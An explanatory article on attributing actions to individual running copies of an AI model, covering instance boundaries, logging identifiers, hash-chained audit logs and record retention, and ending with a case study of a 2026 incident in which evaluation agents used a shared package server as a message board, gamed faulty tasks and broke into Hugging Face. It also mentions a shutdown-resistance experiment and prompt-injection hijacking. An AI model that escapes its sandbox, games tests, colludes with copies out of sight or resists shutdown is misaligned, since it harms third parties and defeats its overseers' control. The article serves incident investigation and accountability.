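# Telling apart running copies of one AI model

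## What is an instance, and why are copies hard to tell apart?

A trained language model is a file of numbers. An operator can load that file onto many machines and run many jobs at once, all using exactly the same numbers. Telling the copies apart means working out which job produced a particular message or action. People mostly ask this after something has gone wrong, but a business may also want to know whether the agent now accepting its offer is the one it bargained with yesterday.

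If a company runs a thousand copies of one model to answer customers' e-mail, one copy might tell a customer, from the ordinary support address, to pay her invoice into a stranger's bank account. Until the company finds out which copy sent the message, it does not know which copy to stop, which other customers to warn, or what caused the problem. It needs to know the cause because different causes need different remedies. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that copies of one system can behave differently because of what a user told them, because an attacker has hijacked one of them, or because one has malfunctioned.

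The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Training sets them, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context differs from job to job. It is everything the model has received or written so far in that job: the company's standing instructions, the customer's e-mails, database search results, and notes saved from earlier work. A model on its own only continues text. To send e-mail, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its context, carries out the actions it requests and stores its notes. The model and harness together make an agent. An instance is one running use of a model, with its own context and history, and two instances are copies if they have the same weights. A run is the recorded course of one instance from start to end, and the record is its transcript.

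### From model family to single action

"Which AI sent the message?" has at least eight true answers, some of them far too broad to help.

| Level | What a name at this level picks out | In the e-mail case |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Every model a developer releases under one name | All thousand copies and a great many elsewhere |
| Version | One exact set of weights | All thousand copies and other firms' copies |
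| Harness or product | The software, instructions and tools around the model | Every copy in the support product |
| Operator | Whoever runs the instances and holds their records | The company |
| Account | The login or key under which instances act | Every copy that can use the support mailbox |
| Machine | The hardware that did the computing | Whatever jobs it was serving at that moment |
| Run | One instance from start to end | One copy |
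| Single action | One step within a run | The sending of that one message |

A clue that helps identify the sender at one level, such as the model version, usually doesn't help at more specific levels, such as the individual copy. If an expert can tell from the wording that a particular version wrote the message, the company still doesn't know which copy wrote it, since all thousand copies run that version. The same finding could be very useful to a customer who did not know whether she was dealing with the company's software at all.

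Security engineers distinguish similar levels of identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the identity of a model, an agent (a configured deployment with its instructions and tools), a workload (a particular process running on a particular host) and an authority delegated by a person or organisation. Two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity, however differently they behave. One agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once, which infrastructure can tell apart at the workload level. But a workload credential only identifies a process and doesn't guarantee what it will do next. According to figures cited in the paper, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys, so a record of the key doesn't show which agent used it.

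In large services, runs do not correspond neatly to machines. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that successive turns of one conversation may go to servers in different cities, and that a single graphics processor, or GPU (the chip that does most of the arithmetic), may handle several conversations in parallel. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, emphasizes that clusters of GPUs often mix together the computations for many different replies. A hardware trace may therefore lead to a chip that was serving dozens of customers, and a single run may leave traces on many chips.

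Even identifying the run, as in the bottom row of the table, can be too coarse. Suppose the copy in the e-mail case worked properly for six hours and then read a message in which an attacker had hidden instructions. The attack did not affect anything the copy sent before then, but the run's identifier covers those messages too. Chan and colleagues suggest in a footnote that future identifiers might refer to an instance only as it operated between two given times.

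### Where one instance ends

Chan and colleagues define an instance as something that "corresponds to a user and a history of interaction". For a chatbot, this is roughly one chat session. They draw the line there because an instance's history shapes its next reply, so a malfunction an hour ago matters to anyone dealing with that instance now. What another instance did an hour ago has no effect on it unless the two interact or act on the same thing in the world, such as one user's bank account.

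Philosophers who ask what a user is talking to have reached a similar view. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin also favour a virtual instance, but they disagree with him about conversations in which the service switches models partway through, say from a quick model to a slower one that reasons at length. Chalmers counts one thread that continues through the switch, while they count a new instance with each model. An investigator can use either count as long as the transcript records which model wrote each reply.

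Harder trouble comes from things that operators do to instances every day.

A user can fork a conversation by copying it at the twentieth message and continuing the two versions separately. Chan and colleagues treat the branches as separate instances because each can now behave independently. They apply this rule strictly, so even regenerating a reply creates a new instance. When software combines two users' instances into one, they count the result as a new instance too, because the originals could continue alongside it. The strict rule is useful for tracing, but some of the instances it separates are hard to tell apart. The two branches share their first twenty messages, so any clue based on those messages fits both equally well, and only what happened after the fork can distinguish them. Assigning the shared messages to the original instance or to all its descendants makes no practical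 difference, provided somebody keeps a link from each branch to its ancestor.

Restoring a run after a reset looks simpler but can be worse. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, distinguish several operations that people tend to lump together: restarting a process in the same environment, resuming a saved session, migrating to a new machine or model, replicating one saved state so that two executions run concurrently, and forking off an agent with its own identity and private state. The first two preserve continuity as long as the same saved state comes back. But suppose the copy in the e-mail case sent its message at ten past two, crashed, and was restored from a state saved at two o'clock. Its context now has no trace of the message, so if the company asks, it will deny having sent anything. In effect, the reset has created a fork, one branch of which sent the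 message and then ended.

The old process may also not have fully ended. In one test, Zhao and Zhao deliberately interrupted a worker in the middle of a task. The system recovered, rejected a late reply from before the interruption, and recorded the task as completed once. It could reject the reply because their adapter gives every attempt a new random label and accepts only a response that carries the current one. A system without such a label may record the late reply under the restored run, and an investigator will then blame the wrong run.

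An agent with a large job often starts other instances, or helpers, and gives each a piece of it. A helper has its own context, which usually begins with a brief written by its parent, so it is an instance in its own right on any reasonable definition. But if the brief told it to send the fraudulent message, identifying the helper doesn't show where the instruction came from, which is what the company cares about. Chan and colleagues want records to link ancestor and descendant instances. In their example, a user tells one instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates many others, each aimed at one person. Without the link, an investigator would have to work out separately for each instance that it belonged to the campaign.

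Shared memory is the hardest case for the definition. Chan and colleagues admit that their short definition ignores memory, and the longer treatment in their appendix covers forks and merges but has no rule for notes that outlast a session. Agents now routinely keep such notes. The benchmark in *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) is a clear example. For each combination of model and profile, the test software writes an identity file once into a private directory and then opens 32 fresh conversations. None of them sees the others' dialogue, but all use the same directory, so only the stored state, including any permitted changes, carries over from one conversation to the next.

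Suppose two of the e-mail copies share a memory file. On Monday, one reads an attacker's message and saves a note giving the "new" bank details. On Thursday, the other reads the note and sends the details to a customer. The fault entered during Monday's run, so an investigation that stops at Thursday's run will miss it. Sharing the file also weakens other evidence. A detail that appeared in only one conversation normally points to that conversation, but once it is in the file, any run that can read the file could have used it. A name stored in the file does not help either, because copying an agent's directory to two servers gives both the same identifier, as Zhao and Zhao observe.

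### Which "same AI" matters

Forks, helpers and shared files connect separate runs, and other connections matter to people who worry about collusion, in which copies work together against their operator. A monitor may share its original training with the model it watches but have different weights because of later training. An instance that writes a program and then reviews it for security flaws in the same context carries internal computations from the writing into the review. If the operator puts a new instruction at the front of the context for the review, the two steps still share most of their text but not those computations. Two instances that share only their weights at run time may have learned from a single joint reward in training, or may play the same role, such as critic. These ties help predict which copies will act alike, but they don't show which copy acted.

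*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity that matter to the law. Thin identity connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that chose the harmful act. The paper illustrates thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. In the example, Anna is blamed whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must tell them apart. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and the law should treat them as one.

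On this view, whether the thousand e-mail copies are one agent or a thousand depends on whether they pursue common goals, and there is little evidence on real models. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Palisade Research told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to their copies. That may be right, but a dramatic sentence in a prompt could change behaviour for other reasons.

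They list six obstacles to thick identification: swarms of instances, cooperation between different companies' models, gradual replacement of an agent's parts, rapid creation and deletion, copying, and the difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour. The last is a good reason to keep goals out of the definition of an instance, because we can examine contexts and transcripts directly but can only infer goals from them. A court that wanted to treat forty runs as a single agent would still need to know what each run had done.

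Thin identity doesn't always require finding the exact copy. If one company runs all thousand copies, we know which organisation is responsible without knowing which copy acted. But if the copies serve a thousand different users, picking the wrong copy means accusing the wrong person.

### What copies have in common

The basic difficulty fits in one formula. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From the weights *W* and the context *c* it computes a probability for every possible next token; a sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities; the drawn token joins the context, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole message *y*, made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, is therefore

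*p*(*y* | *W*, *c*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *W*, *c*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *W*, *c*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *W*, *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

To decide from the text alone between copy *i* and copy *j*, an investigator compares how probable the message was for each:

*p*(*y* | *W*, *c*ᵢ) / *p*(*y* | *W*, *c*ⱼ).

The same *W* appears in the numerator and denominator of the ratio. Analysts of human authorship can rely on differences in people's vocabulary, schooling and habits, but copies have all of these in common. If their contexts are also identical, the ratio is exactly 1 for every possible message, so even a skilled reader has no basis in the message for favoring either copy.

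When the contexts differ, some words in the e-mail help identify the copy that wrote it, but most do not. Suppose the fraudulent e-mail addresses the customer by a nickname that occurs in only one copy's context. That copy might write the nickname at that point with a probability of 0.3, and another copy with a probability of 0.0001, which makes the nickname 3,000 times as likely to come from the first. "Kind regards" is about equally likely from all thousand copies, so it doesn't help the company identify the writer. The calculation also requires the contexts, which an operator may have kept but the customer, who has only the message, has not seen.

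The intermediate results a model stores as it reads add almost nothing to help identify an instance, because the weights and the context determine all of them. Anyone with both could rebuild the store on another machine, apart from small numerical differences caused by the hardware and how it schedules the work. The store is large even for Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when this model predicts the token after the first hundred or so, it draws on about 64,000 separate channels of information from earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They offer this as evidence that a conversation has real internal continuity.

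Chance also separates copies indirectly. Two copies that start with the same context will sooner or later draw different tokens, and because each token joins the context, their contexts then diverge. The draws don't identify a copy unless someone recorded them. Because the draws are random, differences between two texts are also poor evidence that different copies wrote them. Otsuka and colleagues note that identical inputs can give different outputs, so an agent has no stable behaviour that could identify it the way a face or an iris identifies a person.

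The remaining differences are in an instance's surroundings: the time of the action, the network address, the key that authorised it, the files that changed, and the hardware. Evidence of these is mostly outside the text, in records that the operator or another party keeps. Occasionally the surroundings also affect the computation itself. Chan and colleagues mention that when two instances run on one GPU, a programming error or an arithmetic approximation could let one interfere with the other, so their contexts would no longer be fully separate.

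### Four tasks

Investigators speak loosely of "identifying" the copy, and the word covers four tasks that differ a good deal in difficulty.

The easiest task is attribution in a closed set. The company's mail server shows that the message came from inside the support product, so one of the thousand copies must have sent it. Those copies are the candidate set, and the investigator only has to find the one that fits best. A weak clue may be enough to choose between two candidates. Even a poor method will always name a copy, which is dangerous because it may be the wrong one.

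In an open set, the true source may be missing from the list. For example, the company may have only the customer's screenshot, and an outsider may have forged the sender's address and written the text with the same model. The best match among the thousand is then a copy that didn't write the text, so the investigator needs a minimum standard of fit and must be able to answer "none of these" when no copy meets it. Arbel and colleagues open their article with an invented case like this, set in 2030, in which a swarm of agents sent to speed up a home internet connection ends up on a defence contractor's network. The log includes an agent called "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" that no one admits to running, and some of the other agents involved no longer exist. A method that assumed a closed set would pick the surviving Claude that best matched the evidence, even if the true source was gone.

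Linking means determining whether two actions came from the same instance, without identifying which instance it was. If a second customer reports a similar e-mail, the company wants to know whether it has one bad copy or two. Linking requires no list of candidates, so outsiders can attempt it. A bank and a hotel, for example, might find that they have been dealing with the same agent, even though neither can identify it. The keys that agents now present to online services seldom help, because they are specific to a user or a device and, as Chan and colleagues point out, do not carry over between services. Linking can also mislead in the cases described earlier, since two branches of a fork, or two runs with a common memory file, can look like one instance.

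Checking a claimed identity is a narrower task. If an agent says it is the instance that agreed on a price yesterday, the other party only has to accept or reject that claim. The agent's own report is weak evidence. Any attacker can copy a name, and Zhao and Zhao describe how an honest agent can get its own name wrong. The software package, the chat account, the host machine and the model may each have a name, and a newly started session may give any of them when asked who it is.

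## What can the operator's records show?

In the e-mail case, the company's own systems made records as the message went out, so the company does not have to ask its agents which of them wrote to the customer. An investigator can start from the message the customer received and follow the records back to one run. Each record proves something different, and they lead to a run only if each shares a value with the next, such as an address or an identifier.

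### From an e-mail to one run

Suppose the customer forwards the fraudulent message with its headers, the technical lines that mail servers add in transit. The headers include a time (14:10:07), the sender's IP address, an account name ("support") and a message identifier. The company's mail service has an entry with the same identifier, so the e-mail was not forged from outside. This narrows the candidates to anyone or anything that could use the support mailbox, which still includes the company's employees.

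The same entry gives the internal network address the connection came from. A gateway often puts many programs behind one address and distinguishes them only by a port number, which it soon reuses for another connection. With the address, the port and the exact time, the investigator can identify the machine that made the connection, but not yet which program on it did so.

The mail service also logged the key that authorised the sending. This narrows the search only if some of the copies don't have that key.

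Operators commonly run agents in containers, which are sealed-off software environments, with several containers on each machine. The program that starts and stops the containers logs which one had which address and when. Identifying a container takes both the address and the time, because a new container may reuse the address of one that has ended. If the container held only one run, the search is nearly over, but a container can hold dozens.

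Inside the container, the harness logs each tool call, which is an action it carries out at the model's request. The entry for this e-mail gives the tool, the recipient, the text, and the message identifier that the mail service returned. That identifier matches the one on the customer's copy. The entry also rules out the employees as senders, since the harness sent the e-mail in response to a model's output.

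That output came in one response from the model. If the operator stored the response under the provider's identifier for it, the investigator can check that the model produced the instruction and that no bug in the harness changed the recipient. If the operator also stored the input, she can see what the model had read. The harness made the request as part of a conversation, and the conversation's identifier links it to the run's other requests, so she can find the run and read its transcript from the start.

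She could have skipped several of these steps, because the message identifier alone connects the customer's copy to the tool call. The steps in between are useful when that identifier is missing, and otherwise they provide a check on the harness's log. Without an exact identifier, she has to match entries by time, which is imprecise. If each of the thousand copies sends an e-mail every 100 seconds, ten leave the company every second. If the clocks behind two logs can differ by two seconds in either direction, a match by time leaves a four-second window containing about forty possible e-mails.

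### What the identifiers refer to

Logs from different programs are easier to combine if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises operational records, has conventions for generative AI. It records each operation, such as a model request or a tool call, as a span. Each span has its own identifier and usually includes its parent's, and all the spans of one job share a trace identifier. A trace identifier doesn't always identify a single run, because a trace can cover one question from a user, which is a small part of a run, or a workflow in which several helpers took part.

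Of the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the conversation identifier comes closest to identifying an instance, because it represents a session or thread and links the messages in it. The agent identifier is easier to misread, because it is defined only as "the unique identifier of the GenAI agent". Its example value begins with "asst_", OpenAI's prefix for its assistants, which were saved configurations that could serve many conversations. A developer who follows the example will give all thousand e-mail copies the same agent identifier.

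A log that follows the conventions can still lack what the investigator needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires software to record the conversation identifier only when it is available, and makes recording the chat history optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* allows developers who manage the history themselves to add the conversation identifier, but doesn't require it. The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release there.

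Some agent software already fills in the useful fields. According to documentation from Honeycomb, which sells log-analysis software, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code records the conversation identifier, the requested model and the tool name itself. Calls from helper agents are harder to identify. In *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a developer of the web-publishing system Drupal describes a thread label that is the same for a parent agent's calls and its helpers' calls. Separate, improvised fields hold the request and its parent, and every program that displays the trail has to rebuild the grouping. An investigator who relied on the thread label alone could not tell whether the parent or a helper had sent the e-mail.

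The companies that serve models assign their own identifiers. According to Apidog's *Open AI (ChatGPT)*, a copy of OpenAI's reference, OpenAI's programming interface (API) returns a request identifier and the name of the customer organisation with each response. The response also has its own identifier. A run that calls the model 200 times therefore produces 200 request identifiers, and the operator can match them to the run only if it logged which run made each request. Anthropic's API also returns identifiers for the request, the organisation and the message, and Google's Gemini API returns one for each response.

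Despite its name, OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" field describes the serving system's configuration, which many running copies can share. *The chat completion object*, a copy of another page of OpenAI's reference, defines it as representing "the backend configuration that the model runs with", and NVIDIA's *ChatCompletionResponse* uses almost the same words for the field of that name in NVIDIA's software. xAI's guide, copied in Apidog's *Fingerprint*, compares the fingerprint to version control for the serving system. Thousands of unrelated customers can receive the same value on the same afternoon, and a long run can receive two different values if the provider updates its servers partway through. The field helps an investigator who wants to reproduce a response, because it shows whether the serving system has changed since.

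| Field | What it identifies | Does it name a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The customer that pays for the requests | No |
| System fingerprint | The configuration of the provider's servers | No |
| Agent identifier | An agent, often a saved configuration | Only if the developer assigns a new one for each run |
| Service instance identifier (OpenTelemetry) | One running copy of a program | Only if that program handles a single run |
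| Trace identifier | One job, across several programs | Sometimes; it may cover part of a run or several runs |
| Conversation identifier | One session or thread | Usually, if branches and helpers get their own |
| Request, response or tool-call identifier | One event | Only through a log that connects the event to the run |

Operators can fill the gap with little effort. OpenAI lets a customer attach up to 16 labelled values, each up to 512 characters long, to an object such as a stored response, and one of them could be the operator's own run identifier. Some identifiers also include the time they were created. According to http.dev's *X-Request-ID*, one common type, the version 7 UUID, stores this time in its first 48 bits. An investigator can date a request from such an identifier alone, provided the clock of the machine that created it was right.

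### When two copies share a key

Suppose two copies, A and B, run in the same container and use the same key for the support mailbox. The company has turned off the recording of message contents to protect its customers' privacy, so the harness logs only that a tool call took place. These are the entries around the time of the fraudulent e-mail:

| Log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | 14:10:07.4 | Message to the customer; key "support-mail"; container 12 |
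| Harness, container 12 | 14:10:06.9 | Run A; send e-mail; succeeded |
| Harness, container 12 | 14:10:07.2 | Run B; send e-mail; succeeded |

The mail service sent another message from container 12 to someone else within the same second. Its clock and the harness's clock can differ by a second, so the order of the entries doesn't show which run sent which message. The credential, container and tool match both runs. The investigator has narrowed a thousand candidates to two but can't narrow them further. Picking B because its time is nearer would be little better than chance.

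A run identifier in the mail service's own entry would link each message to its run. The harness would attach the identifier to every request it sends to the mail service, which would store it beside the message identifier. The entry for the customer's message would then show "run B", identifying which transcript to open. A tool-call identifier would work equally well, because the harness's log connects each tool call to a run. Neither identifier would require the company to store what its customers wrote.

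The harness has to add this field, since a hijacked copy that wrote its own label could write the other copy's. Even then, if the copies can run commands in the container, A could read the key, contact the mail service directly and label its request "run B". The mail service's entry would be false, though the lack of a matching tool call in the harness's records would be a warning. To prevent this, the company can give each run its own credential, keep it out of the other runs' reach, and log which run received it. OpenAI offers short-lived access tokens for its own API as an alternative to ordinary keys, but these don't show which run made a request if several runs share one.

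### Logs that reveal tampering

So far the investigator has trusted the logs. Someone with access might have altered them, perhaps an employee with something to hide or an agent that could write to the log directory. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. It depends on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string in such a way that nobody can, in practice, find a second record with the same string. Each entry includes the hash of the one before. If *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and *h*ᵢ its hash, then

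*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

If somebody changes entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 501. To hide the change, the intruder has to recompute every entry from 501 to the end. A computer can do that in a fraction of a second, so the chain alone gives little protection against a person who controls the whole log. It gives much more if someone outside has a copy of a recent hash, because the recomputed log won't match it. The outside copy also exposes an intruder who deletes the last ten entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

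In *AGTP Identifier Chain*, Hood (2026) builds a complete trail from agent to action around such a log. AGTP is a proposed protocol for the requests that agents send to services and to one another. An operator who sets up an agent creates a signed founding document, and its hash becomes the Agent-ID. The document names an owner, the person or organisation accountable for the agent. A Session-ID and a Task-ID can group several requests. The caller gives each request a Request-ID, and the responding agent gives its reply a Response-ID. Before an action goes ahead, policy-checking software assigns one identifier to its evaluation and another to its verdict. The action itself gets an Action-ID.

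The responding agent puts all of these into one record, adds the hash of its previous record, and signs the result. The hash of the signed record is its Audit-ID. An auditor starts with the latest Audit-ID, checks each record's hash and signature, and works backwards to the agent's first record, which has 64 zeros in place of a previous hash. If an action depended on another agent's action, the record also includes that agent's identifier and Audit-ID, so an auditor could trace a helper's e-mail back to the parent that ordered it. The agent also sends the Audit-ID with each reply, so the other party has a copy of the hash if the operator later rewrites the log.

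No standards body has adopted the design. In May 2026, Hood published it as an individual draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. He revised it on 1 June, and the IETF's page for that revision shows no consensus and no route to publication. The draft expires on 3 December 2026 unless he renews it.

The scheme may not distinguish copies of the same agent. The Agent-ID belongs to the agent that the operator set up, so if the company sets up one support agent and runs a thousand copies, they all have the same Agent-ID. The Session-ID could separate them, but Hood makes it optional. Without it, the copies' records would either alternate in a single chain or, if two copies wrote at the same moment without coordinating, split the chain by giving two records the same predecessor. An auditor who found such a split would know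 that more than one copy had been writing, but not which copy wrote which record. An operator that wanted to trace runs would have to set up a separate agent for each run or require a Session-ID.

A hash chain also cannot correct an entry that was false from the start. If the harness writes "run A" beside something that run B did, the chain preserves the mistake. A less careful system could have made this kind of mistake in Zhao and Zhao's recovery test by recording the late reply under the restored run. A signature has a similar limit, since it proves only that the signer had the key.

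Hood concedes that the chain gives no protection if someone steals an agent's signing key. He proposes revoking the agent and treating its later records as suspect, while records from before the revocation remain valid. That seems too generous, because if a thief takes the key on Monday and the operator notices and revokes the agent on Wednesday, two days of forged records will count as genuine.

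### What operators should keep, and for how long

Even a well-designed chain of records is useless once the operator has deleted one of them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask developers and the companies that deploy agents to store, by default, complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component of the agent. They also want the operator to keep timestamps, locations, anonymised user and session identifiers, and model or component identifiers with the logs. The anonymised identifiers will connect two logs only if the operator replaces the original identifier with the same value in both.

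For each tool, they ask for the calls the agent attempted, the information returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use. They also want a record of whether the agent got access with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself. In the shared-key example, that record would have shown the company, before anything went wrong, that the mail service could not tell its copies apart. Operators should also record the exact model and system version and settings such as the random seed, so that an incident can be reconstructed.

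Complete logs are expensive and full of private information, so Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that the operator can extend when an incident needs investigation. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if Anthropic detected a violation of its rules. They recommend longer storage where mistakes could be serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

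Keeping transcripts for a fixed period works well for accidents that somebody notices quickly, but less well for agents with lasting memory. If one run saves false bank details and another uses them 40 days later, a company that deletes transcripts after 30 days will have lost the transcript of the first run, in which the attack succeeded. It would be sensible for the company to keep the transcript of any run that wrote to shared memory for as long as the note survives, or at least to store the run's identifier with the note.

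Outsiders usually see much less than the operator does. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an e-mail with hidden instructions. Public advisories described the flaw but did not include the e-mail as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs or the model's written reasoning, which an investigator would also need to find out why the model obeyed. A user who reports a problem to OpenAI can supply the conversation identifier, which OpenAI can use to find the logs, but the user cannot open them herself.

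European law will require some of this record-keeping. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU's Omnibus law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that only answers customers' e-mail probably belongs to neither group.

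Even for high-risk systems, the general rule in Article 12 does not require an identifier for each running copy. It lists the purposes the logs must serve, including spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. Hood claims that, for a high-risk action, the absence of his evaluation identifier would itself be a compliance failure. But the Act mentions no such identifier, and an operator could presumably comply by keeping other records.

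### Finding the run and finding the fault

With good records, the company can say with confidence that run B sent the e-mail, but it may still not know what went wrong. Run B may have relied on a note that another run wrote, or followed a brief from its parent. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into system factors such as training and the harness, contextual factors such as a malicious message, and errors in the agent's own handling of the task. One incident can have all three. The agent's written reasoning can help to separate them, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its output.

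*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can find the fault in a failed run by reading the log. The researchers collected failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The dataset, Who&When, records which agent took each step, so the methods tested did not have to work that out. The best method still named the responsible agent only 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time.

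A model that received the whole log at once was better at naming the agent, while one that went through the log a step at a time was better at finding the decisive step. Scores were higher for agents than for steps partly because a log has a handful of agents and often dozens of steps, so a guess at the agent is much more likely to be right. Finding the decisive step also requires judging what would have happened if that step had gone differently, which the log doesn't record.

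Later in 2025, West, Weng and colleagues put that question to the model directly in *Abduct, Act, Predict*. The model had to infer a hidden cause for the failure, propose a minimal correction, and then predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded. It found the decisive step in 47.5% of the Who&When logs from automatically built systems and 29.3% of those from hand-designed systems. At these accuracies, a company that relied on the model's answer alone would fix the wrong step more often than the right one, though these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

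## How have investigators traced real incidents to particular runs?

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had detailed records of an intruder but did not know whose it was, while OpenAI did not know that any of its tens of thousands of runs had attacked anyone. The two companies linked the intruder to OpenAI's runs about a day after an alarm went off at OpenAI. Working out which run had written which message took until mid-August.

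The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. But they all got software packages from the same internal server, and they began leaving each other messages on it. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, which eventually led them to Hugging Face.

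### Whose agents were they?

Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not yet know who was behind it, according to *Hugging Face did not know at the time of its own disclosure*, an article by the security vendor Secure Blink.

Hugging Face could still reconstruct much of what had happened. In its later account, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, it says it recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with logs from its own servers. The quoted passage refers to "the agent", although hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. Many runs that work through one outside machine can look like a single intruder to the victim.

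Hugging Face also had to correct its first statement of how long the attack lasted. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the whole recovered campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half. The difference affects which runs could have taken part in each stage. A run that ended on 10 July could have helped to prepare the attack but could not have acted inside Hugging Face's systems, which the agents entered on 11 July.

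OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's investigation began with a different event on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in its research systems. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

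The responders then found that the agents had been storing files in somebody else's account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server.

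Each of these matches could have had another explanation. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI concluded from the credentials only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The login for the storage account had also leaked publicly. The server name is harder to explain another way, though an outsider who had broken into that server might have attacked Hugging Face through it. An unconnected attacker would have needed all these coincidences at once, so together the matches were good evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, though they did not show which runs were involved.

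The published timelines are less independent than they seem, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account of the incident (Fortune, 2026). They also differ in places. Dubach dates the first recovered command with full control of an outside sandbox to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI says the agents first ran code in a customer's sandbox at the cloud company Modal at 08:30 that day, and first had confirmed full control at 11:34. If both mean the same sandbox, either OpenAI's timeline omits several hours of activity or the two companies define control differently.

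### Earlier alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had already connected suspicious activity to ExploitGym once. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was probing machines on the research network. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym evaluation and noticed that its agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. They had identified the right evaluation, but not which of its many runs were responsible.

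The server's own access records could not have narrowed the search much further, because many research jobs used the same credential for the package server by design. This is the shared-key problem from the e-mail case on a much larger scale. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, after the agents' activity had taken the server down. Nothing in its report suggests that each run then received its own credential.

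OpenAI also had to decide which events did not belong to the incident. In May, agents doing unrelated research had used publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials, and on 26 May some of them created a repository there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting these events to the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed, although both involved OpenAI's agents misusing the same kind of credential on the same website.

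Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alarm on 19 July. The runs were connected to Hugging Face the next day, a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents and eleven days after the agents' first recovered action. Identifying individual authors required a separate investigation.

### From a message to a run

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. They attribute roughly 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal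 research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

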